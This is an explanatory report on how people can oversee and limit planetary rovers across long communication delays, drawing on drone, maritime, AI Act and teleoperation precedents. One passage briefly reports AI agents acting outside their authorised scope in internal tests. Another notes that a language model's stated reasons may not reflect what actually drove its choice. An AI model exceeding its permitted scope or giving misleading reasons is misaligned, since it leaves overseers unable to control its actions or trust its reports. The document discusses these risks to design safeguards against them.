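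Operators of larger drones also have to consider air traffic controllers. In the United States, they agree with controllers beforehand on what the aircraft will do if it loses its link, such as which route it will take and where it will circle. When the link fails, the drone's transponder can send the code 7400, which signals that it is following that plan. Controllers can't command the drone, but they know where to expect it and can move other aircraft out of its way.

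This arrangement would suit robots on other worlds well. A rover operator could file its contact-loss plan with nearby missions, stating for example that the rover will back up 20 m and park. An Indian team with a lander in the area would then know what to expect during a blackout without needing access to the rover's software. A drone's operator treats a lost link as an emergency, but a Mars rover is out of contact for most of every sol. If it returned to its starting point each time, it would make no progress, so its plan would have to distinguish expected gaps from unexpected ones.

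European drone law defines an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot can't intervene during it. By that definition, every drive on Mars is autonomous, even when Perseverance follows an exact path sent from Earth. The law excludes autonomous drone flights from its lowest-risk category. An operator can get permission for them in a higher-risk category after assessing the risks, but it must assign the pilot's responsibilities to somebody. Regulators could adopt that approach for rovers almost unchanged.

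### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first global code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July but isn't yet binding. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the code and report what they learn.

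The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment. A remotely controlled or autonomous ship must be as safe as a conventional one. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) lists connectivity, remote operations centres and search and rescue among the subjects the code covers. Drafts of the code defined an "operational envelope", the conditions in which the ship can work safely, and required planned fallback states for when it can't stay within them, which might include losing its link. The right fallback depends on where the ship is. It might slow down or hold its position in open water, but stopping in a busy channel could cause a collision.

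That approach suits space better than a single safe mode, because what counts as safe also changes during a mission. Each fallback also needs testing, since Schiaparelli's fallback for disagreeing sensors was the wrong one.

The ship's master always keeps overall responsibility, even when not on board. A State could easily adapt this rule by requiring each company to name one person on Earth who answers for the robot, including while it is out of contact. The regulator would then have someone to question when the signal returned. Naming someone wouldn't make intervention any faster, though, and it would be unfair to blame that person for a choice that managers made years earlier.

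The space station and satellite industries already borrow heavily from older forms of transport, and the International Institute of Space Law's working group on AI has also looked to air and maritime law for standards. However, if a ship's fallback fails, a tug or a boarding party can usually reach it, an advantage no rover has.

### A stop button on Mars

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers human intervention more directly. It requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

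The Act probably doesn't reach an ordinary exploration rover, because its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, policing and the supply of electricity, but not planetary exploration. AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as some machinery, and a lawyer might argue that a digging robot is such a product. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could cover a science rover but perhaps not one that a mining company uses to find ice for sale. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, so a company driving a rover from Germany couldn't escape it merely because the rover was on Mars.

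If Article 14 did apply, a stop button in Germany would be a weak form of control because its signal would take minutes to reach Mars. But under the article, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. An operator could argue that the "similar procedure" is a rule on the rover that halts it when its position becomes uncertain or a person fails to renew its permission to drive. That reading seems reasonable for halting safely, but such a rule doesn't let a person reject a bad decision that the rover hasn't identified as bad, which is much of the point of human oversight.

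### Which rules would work on another world?

| Rule | What it relies on | Would it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone regains its link or lands | Somewhere safe to land, and usually someone to collect it | Yes for a rover that can retrace its tracks or a rotorcraft with a landing site it has already checked |
| A drone operator files a lost-link plan | Other people who know the plan and can keep clear | Yes, if operators share the plan before contact ends |
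| A ship enters a fallback state suited to its location | Power, room to wait and eventual rescue | Partly, because nobody can rescue the robot |
| A ship's master stays responsible | A named person with real authority | Yes |
| A person presses a stop button | A signal that arrives before the harm | Near the Moon, or for slow problems; elsewhere the robot needs its own stopping rule |
| A spacecraft sets a period it can survive alone | Honest estimates and good tests | Yes, since engineers wrote it for spacecraft |

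A drone that has landed in a field is usually safe until someone finds it, but a solar-powered rover parked in a crater may freeze within days. Any rule that requires a robot to stop therefore also needs to specify how long the robot can stay stopped without damage. If that time is shorter than the longest likely loss of contact, the robot needs permission to do something more, such as drive to a sunny slope.

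These rules help least during landings, because a lander can't pause its descent. A regulator who wants to protect equipment on the surface has to act before launch, by moving the landing site farther away or asking to see the tests.

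## Can people exercise control earlier, from nearer by, or afterwards?

A regulator's best chance to act comes before launch, but a Mars rover may work for years afterwards, and nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. Its operators can still set limits before each gap in contact, put a person or a computer closer to the rover, or check a record of what it did. Limits mostly replace intervention, because they can rule out an action without anyone sending a command. A person nearby can intervene directly. Records help with supervision and accountability, but they come too late to prevent the harm they describe.

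### Writing a permission

Perseverance already drives around keep-out zones and within slope limits that people set. Eurasia Review's October 2026 proposal would have operators put all such limits into one explicit mandate, covering where the robot may go, what it may do, which resources it must protect, how it may recover from a fault, and which decisions need fresh approval. People allow the robot to decide for itself within these authorised limits. Engineers could write the limits so that software can check them against the robot's actual condition.

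A permission for a solar-powered rover on Mars might read like this.

| Term | Permission for sols 410 to 412 |
|---|---|
| Area | The corridor on map 12, which is 800 m long and 60 m wide. Stay at least 100 m from other missions' equipment. |
| Allowed actions | Drive, take pictures, and use the laser on rocks that match the scientists' description. |
| Short-lived events | Film up to two dust devils a sol, using no more than 20 watt-hours on each. |
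| Protected energy reserve | Keep 500 watt-hours in the battery for staying warm and in contact while parked. Stop work at 550. |
| Lost position | If the position could be wrong by more than 5 m, stop and try up to three times to match the map. Resume only after a match. |
| Expiry | 18:00 local time on sol 412, or earlier if the cameras show that the map is wrong. Then park and keep the radio on. |
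| Reserved for Earth | Leaving the corridor, entering damp-looking ground, touching the ground with the arm, drilling, sealing a tube, or spending the reserve on anything else. |

The rover's energy reserve must cover the longest wait it should expect. If it uses 30 watts when parked and might go 14 hours without sunlight or contact, it needs at least 420 watt-hours.

**30 watts × 14 hours = 420 watt-hours**

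The sample adds 80 watt-hours as a margin. The same calculation for a two-week solar conjunction gives 10,080 watt-hours, far more than a rover's battery could hold. A permission for conjunction would therefore have to depend on how much energy the rover can generate each sol.

The line on lost position follows an example in the proposal. A rover that works out its position again and continues along its corridor is still acting under the original permission, but regaining its position doesn't authorize it to drive onto ground nobody has checked.

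Because the permission has an expiry time, the rover stops if it receives no further message. Otherwise, it could keep acting on the permission after the facts it was based on had changed, for instance because another State had landed a spacecraft in the corridor.

A government supervising a company could read such a permission in a few minutes. After an accident, investigators could compare it with what the rover did, which would help with the questions of fault and proof.

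### What the limits miss

The Mars rover Opportunity was following its planned route when it dug itself into a ripple. Its planners had seen no need to limit wheel slip on that ground. Eurasia Review acknowledges that a machine can follow all its rules and still have the wrong rules for the conditions it meets. It recommends testing difficult combinations of conditions, such as an outdated command arriving when only some of the sensors have recovered. Such tests are worth doing, but engineers can only test combinations they have thought of.

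Operators can add a general rule that the rover stops whenever its readings fall outside the range seen in tests. This would catch some surprises but also cause false alarms. It would not have helped Opportunity, whose routine readings looked normal.

Tight limits have a different drawback. A dust devil can pass in minutes, so a rover that needs approval to turn its camera will miss it. Eurasia Review proposes authorising predictable kinds of short-lived event in advance and stating how much of the rover's resources each may use, as the sample does for dust devils. That doesn't help with an event nobody predicted, which might be the most valuable one of the mission.

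It would be sensible to let the rover photograph anything unusual from where it stands, because taking a photograph uses few resources and changes nothing. Lopez-Francos and colleagues make a similar distinction in their design for crewed spacecraft. The software may choose information-gathering actions from an approved list, but it normally needs the crew's approval for actions that change the vehicle's configuration. This distinction is harder to apply to a rover, because driving closer for a better look gathers information but also puts the rover at risk.

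Limits also work only if the software keeps to them. In 2026, general-purpose AI agents on Earth acted outside their authorised scope. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This matters for a rover only if its operators put such a model in command on board, which nobody did when Claude drafted routes for Perseverance.

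If operators did put a model on board, they shouldn't rely on it to enforce its own limits. In Lopez-Francos and colleagues' design, a language model can propose an inspection by a robot, but it can't steer the robot or approve its own request. Each request must specify a target, the permitted types of sensor, stopping conditions and a time limit, and separate software checks it against the rules. A rover could use the same arrangement, with simple software blocking any drive outside the corridor, whatever reason came with the request. The checking software would still depend on a correct position estimate.

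### When contact returns

A command that was right when people sent it can be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose engineers tell a rover to turn left and drive 30 m through a gap between two boulders. While the message waits for a relay pass, the rover detects a damp-looking patch and backs up 12 m along its tracks, as its operators had earlier instructed it to do in such cases. If it then carries out the new command, it will turn left in the wrong place and may drive straight towards a boulder.

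An expiry time on the message wouldn't reliably prevent this. The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for networks with long delays, stores a message until the next link opens and discards it after a set lifetime. But as Eurasia Review points out, a message can arrive within its lifetime and no longer suit the spacecraft's condition. In the example, the command became wrong as soon as the rover moved.

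The proposal therefore calls for a check after every reconnection, before any important new instruction takes effect. The spacecraft and the ground team would establish:

- which commands the spacecraft carried out and which it rejected
- which permissions have expired
- how the spacecraft is now configured
- whether any old instruction conflicts with something the spacecraft has since done

Engineers and a Mars rover usually couldn't complete this check during a single relay pass. The passes that Masood and colleagues modelled last about nine minutes on average, and a question and its answer usually take longer than that to travel. The rover would therefore have to do part of the check by itself. Engineers could attach conditions to each command, such as the rover's expected position, the state of its arm, its minimum battery charge and the number of the last plan it completed. If any condition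 failed, the rover would reject the command and report why.

This would sometimes waste a sol over a harmless mismatch. Operators could reduce the waste by attaching few conditions to low-risk commands. An order to stop driving should need almost none, but an order to stop sent to a rotorcraft in flight would need a rule that it land first.

### Relays and computers closer to the robot

An orbiter that was always above a rover's horizon would remove the wait for relay passes. Those waits took up nine hours of the decision loop in the earlier example, which lasted 17 hours and 44 minutes. Without them, the loop would take 8 hours and 44 minutes, roughly half as long, assuming that an antenna on Earth was free at both ends. The remaining time would still include 44 minutes of light time.

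Masood and colleagues propose placing one to three satellites 17,030 km above Mars's equator, where an orbit takes one Martian day (a sol) and a satellite stays over the same spot. One could serve both active rovers, and three would cover about 90% of the planet, leaving gaps near the poles. But the distance weakens the signal, so with the radio they assume, a rover could send only about 0.09 gigabits a sol to the high orbit, or 11 one-megabyte photographs. Each additional satellite in low orbit would carry about 0.85 gigabits a sol, so the proposal combines high and low orbits.

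These spacecraft would also carry computers. The computers in low orbit would compress data, look for unusual events and choose what to forward. Those in high orbit would keep shared maps, combine observations from several robots and request follow-up measurements. People on Earth would still set the objectives that need human judgement and plan the overall mission. The design comes from an early feasibility study, which estimates each spacecraft's mass at 0.8 to 1.6 tonnes, and none has been built.

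A computer in Mars orbit would bring more decisions close to the rover without bringing a person any closer, but it could be useful as a second check. A signal from the high orbit reaches the ground in about 0.06 seconds, so the computer could compare the rover's reports with its permission and order it to stop if they conflict. This would protect against a fault in the rover's own computer, but not against a bad map that both machines used. If several missions shared the orbiting computer, a fault in it could affect them all at once.

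**Moonlight** is the European Space Agency's planned network of communication and navigation satellites for the Moon. Eurasia Review describes it and Lunar Pathfinder, a planned relay, as a step towards infrastructure that many landers and rovers could share. Such a network could help most on the far side, where people could then drive a rover much as Soviet crews drove the Lunokhods. Better navigation would also help a rover stay within its authorised limits when the communication link is down.

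Moonlight can't shorten the time a signal takes to reach the Moon, and it won't help a robot on Mars. The link may still fail, so a lunar rover will still need its own rules for losing contact. Leaving those rules out to save money would make the rover more dangerous.

### Astronauts in orbit

A person in orbit around Mars could respond to a rover's trouble within seconds. Astronauts on the International Space Station have tried this kind of control from orbit, using robots on Earth as stand-ins for robots on another world.

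In an experiment called SUPVIS Justin, five astronauts on the International Space Station commanded Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot on wheels at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) near Munich. *The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker* (Lii, Riecke and colleagues, 2018) reports three four-hour sessions in 2017 and 2018. The station was only 400 km up, but a round trip took about 820 milliseconds because the signals passed through relay satellites and a ground station in the United States.

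The astronaut watched video from the robot's camera on a tablet, which marked the objects the robot recognised. When the astronaut touched an object, the tablet showed a short list of possible actions. The astronaut picked one, and the robot planned and made the movements itself. Controllers on Earth also filtered the list so that it showed only commands useful for the task (Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues, 2019, *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*).

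The work became harder from one session to the next:

- In August 2017, Paolo Nespoli had the robot inspect three solar panels, find the faulty one and plug in a diagnostic tool. Two crewmates floated by and wanted a turn, so he gave them a quick lesson, according to ESA's *Jack Fischer operating Justin rover* (2017).
- In March 2018, Scott Tingle had it turn the panels and wipe off dust.
- In the last session, the robot also had to fetch a component and install it.

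The astronauts completed all six task scenarios and reported little mental strain. Because nobody failed, Lii and colleagues couldn't compare success rates, but they noticed that astronauts who had trained beforehand worked faster. The results are good evidence that one person can direct a capable robot across a delay of nearly a second, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar surroundings, because the robot already had models of the objects it handled. A crew at Mars would also have to manage without controllers on Earth adjusting the list of commands during the work.

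An earlier experiment, KONTUR-2, used a direct radio link with a delay of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Cosmonauts in orbit used a joystick to move a robot on Earth and could feel it touch things, including a person's hand. But the link lasted only about ten minutes of each 90-minute orbit, and some of the crew found this kind of control tiring. A crew in low orbit around Mars would have similar gaps in contact with a robot on the surface unless it had relays.

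Being nearby also doesn't help if a person can't interrupt the system. Schmaus and colleagues describe a Canadian test in 2009 in which an astronaut on the space station sent six command sequences to a rover on Earth over three hours. After sending each sequence, the astronaut could not intervene.

**Surface Avatar** extended the idea to a team of robots between 2022 and 2025. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) reports that signals again took about 800 milliseconds to make the round trip, with 4 megabits a second available in each direction. Astronauts could give a robot a task or take over its movements with a joystick and a device that let them feel resistance. In July 2024, Tracy Dyson and Jeanette Epps used several robots to collect rock samples. According to DLR's *Surface Avatar* (2024), researchers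 also studied how a robot told the astronaut that it couldn't carry out a task, and how the astronaut then helped it find a solution.

The last session took place on 24 July 2025. Jonny Kim told a four-legged robot called Spot to find sample containers, and told Rollin' Justin to carry them to a lander. While they worked, he could do other tasks. He then used a rover to carry a smaller four-legged robot, Bert, to a cave. According to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025), the team on Earth had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs. Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated each one until Bert could walk on three legs, then steered it through the cave by joystick. He finished every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours.

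The test with Bert's leg is the most useful part of the experiment for judging what a nearby person adds. If people on Earth had to rate ten ways of walking for a robot on Mars, one at a time, signal travel alone would take from one hour to more than seven. Kim could do it in a single session. The test was easier than a real breakdown because engineers had chosen the fault and Bert already had software for learning a new gait.

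A nearby astronaut also has to pay attention. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that in NASA's 2013 rover tests, each astronaut perceived the situation, understood it and could anticipate what came next more than 67% of the time, so at least one of these could have been missing for almost a third of the time. Handing more work to the robot doesn't always help. In a 2022 test on Mount Etna, the former astronaut Thomas Reiter often used automatic rock collection but was less keen on automatic navigation, which seemed to take him more effort than a joystick (Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon* (2022)).

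The main weakness of this substitute is that nobody is orbiting Mars, and plans for a crewed station near the Moon have stalled. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that NASA paused its Gateway lunar station indefinitely on 24 March 2026 to concentrate on a surface base. The pause has a limited effect on control because people on Earth can already reach most lunar robots in seconds, and astronauts at the base could also command robots nearby.

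At Mars, the crew would have to solve most urgent problems without help from Earth. Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues treat this as one of the major challenges of commanding robots from orbit in *Cosmic Troubleshooting*. Astronauts also sleep and have other work, so a rover under their control would still need authorised limits on what it could do unsupervised.

### One State's astronaut, another State's robot

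In Surface Avatar, American astronauts commanded European robots in Germany, where German law applied and staff could switch the robots off. A future mission might instead have an American astronaut on an American spacecraft orbiting Mars command a rover on Germany's registry.

No rule in the space treaties puts one State in charge of the whole arrangement. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, Germany keeps jurisdiction and control over the rover, and the United States over its spacecraft and the people on board. Germany could therefore refuse the astronaut access to the rover, and the United States could order the astronaut to stop, but neither could simply take charge of the other's part.

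Both States might have to answer for the result. The United States is responsible for what its astronaut does on its behalf, and Germany chose to let the astronaut drive its rover. Under general international law, a State that borrows another State's official can become responsible for what that official does, but only if the official is exercising the borrowing State's governmental authority. Driving a science rover probably doesn't count. The rule would be even less likely to apply if the astronaut still took orders from NASA.

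If the rover damaged a third State's lander, that State might struggle to establish who was responsible, because the launching State could blame the astronaut, whose own State hadn't launched the rover. *Human-Robotic Cooperative Space Exploration*, a 2022 encyclopedia article, lists situations of this kind and suggests a code of conduct that would identify each robotic mission's purpose and area of operations and state in advance who is responsible for damage.

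A written agreement between the two States would be more dependable. It should specify when control passes to the astronaut, who can take it back, whose limits apply and who pays for damage. Engineers could build part of the agreement into the rover by programming it to reject any command outside Germany's permission, whoever sent it. Someone would still have to decide whether the astronaut could override those limits in an emergency, when Germany couldn't reply in time.

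### What a record has to contain

An action record is the stored account of what a robot sensed, chose and did. A list of its movements isn't enough, because the same movement could follow from a good decision or a bad one. To reconstruct a choice, investigators would need:

- the permission, map and software version in use
- the commands the robot received, including those it rejected
- the sensor data behind the choice, with the time, place and quality of each reading
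- the robot's energy, temperature and known faults
- the options it considered and the rule that decided between them
- what happened next

Eurasia Review asks for several of these, so that people can trace each choice to the rule, sensor data, software and resources behind it. Lopez-Francos and colleagues also distinguish between a reading that was never taken, one that failed, and one that found nothing. If a rover drove into another mission's lander, a record with only "no obstacle detected" could mean any of the three. Their system also keeps a log that software can add to but not rewrite.

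Sending all this to Earth is difficult. Suppose a rover chooses a path every metre on a 400 m drive, using two one-megabyte images each time, and writes a two-kilobyte note about each choice.

| Part of the record | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on 400 choices | 0.8 megabytes | About 3 seconds to an orbiter at 2 megabits a second |
| 800 images | 800 megabytes | About 7.5 sols at 0.85 gigabits a sol |

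Sending the notes would take about three and a half hours even on the slow direct link to Earth, at 500 bits a second. Sending the images would displace the science data from more than a week of work. Masood and colleagues report that missions already have to hold back, compress or discard potentially useful data.

A reasonable compromise is for the rover to send its notes after every drive and keep the images until people have read the notes. It could also send a short digital fingerprint of each image, so that investigators could later tell whether anyone had altered the image. It should send more data before any risky step and whenever something unusual happens, such as a sudden stop or an approach to another machine.

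Software could summarize the images, but the summary might contain the mistake that caused the accident. If the rover mistook a solar panel for smooth ground, its summary would probably describe smooth ground. Lopez-Francos and colleagues therefore keep the original image as the main evidence and store the software's interpretation separately.

Even a full record may not explain why a large language model made a choice. Investigators could see the model's inputs and outputs, but a reason the model wrote for its choice might not be what produced it. This is a strong argument for leaving choices that could harm someone else to software that investigators can rerun, like Perseverance's planner.

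### Who may see it?

The operator holds the records, and its government can demand access through a licence or national law. Other States have much weaker rights to see them. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires States to inform the UN, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Article XII opens equipment on other worlds to visits by representatives of other States, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice. The right to visit is little use when the equipment is on Mars and the records are on a company's server.

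Operators have some good reasons for secrecy. A complete record could reveal how the navigation software works or where a mining company has found ice, and export controls may forbid sending technical data abroad. But if only the operator can read the record, a victim has to trust the operator it is accusing to report accurately what the record shows.

States could agree that operators must deposit encrypted records with an independent body, which would open them only after an accident or a serious complaint. Investigators could then see the records from the relevant hours without the operator having to publish everything. The deposit would have to happen automatically when the data reached Earth, because an operator who could choose what to deposit after an accident would be tempted to leave out damaging records.

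### A robot that asks for help

Some robots can ask a person for help when unsure, which would give people a chance to intervene before a doubtful action. The best-known method is KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model lists several possible next steps and estimates how likely each is to be right. In one example, a person asks a robot to put a bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

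The method first needs calibration, which works like this for a single decision with a target of 90%:

1. Engineers collect 99 practice tasks for which they know the right answer.
2. For each task, they subtract the model's probability for the right answer from 1. A high score means the model gave the right answer little chance.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
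4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose a rover gives 62% to passing left of a ridge, 25% to passing right, and less than 10% to each of its other options. It rules out the others, but asks for help because two options remain.

KnowNo's statistical guarantee is that the remaining options will include the right answer at least 90% of the time, on average. If people always choose correctly when asked, the robot will pick the right step at least that often. KnowNo can also calibrate over whole sequences of steps, because a long plan would be unlikely to succeed if each step had only a 90% chance of being right.

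The 90% guarantee applies to all of the robot's decisions together, so the choices it makes alone could be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose the robot faces 100 decisions, asks about 80 and makes 20 alone. About ten errors are allowed under the guarantee, and all ten could be among those 20, so half of its unaided choices could be wrong. A wasted photograph and a wrecked lander also count as equal errors.

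A more serious limit for exploration is that the guarantee holds only if the new tasks resemble the practice tasks. A rover calibrated on dry Martian ground has no guarantee on the first wet patch anyone has seen. The guarantee also doesn't cover the robot misidentifying the scene from its cameras or its wheels failing to move as commanded.

An answer to a robot's question may take a few seconds on Earth but could take almost 18 hours on Mars. If a rover made 20 decisions a sol and asked about a tenth of them, it would wait about 36 hours for answers to each sol's questions. Engineers could accept a higher error rate so that the rover asks fewer questions, but that would weaken the reason for using the method.

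Asking for help is more useful if the rover can do other work while it waits. It could send its question and pictures with the evening relay pass, study nearby rocks, and receive the answer with the next morning's plan. It would then have to check that the answer still applied, as with any other delayed command. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) say in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* that designers must specify what a robot may do when help doesn't arrive in time. A parked rover can simply keep waiting, but a lander would have to act on its best guess during its descent.
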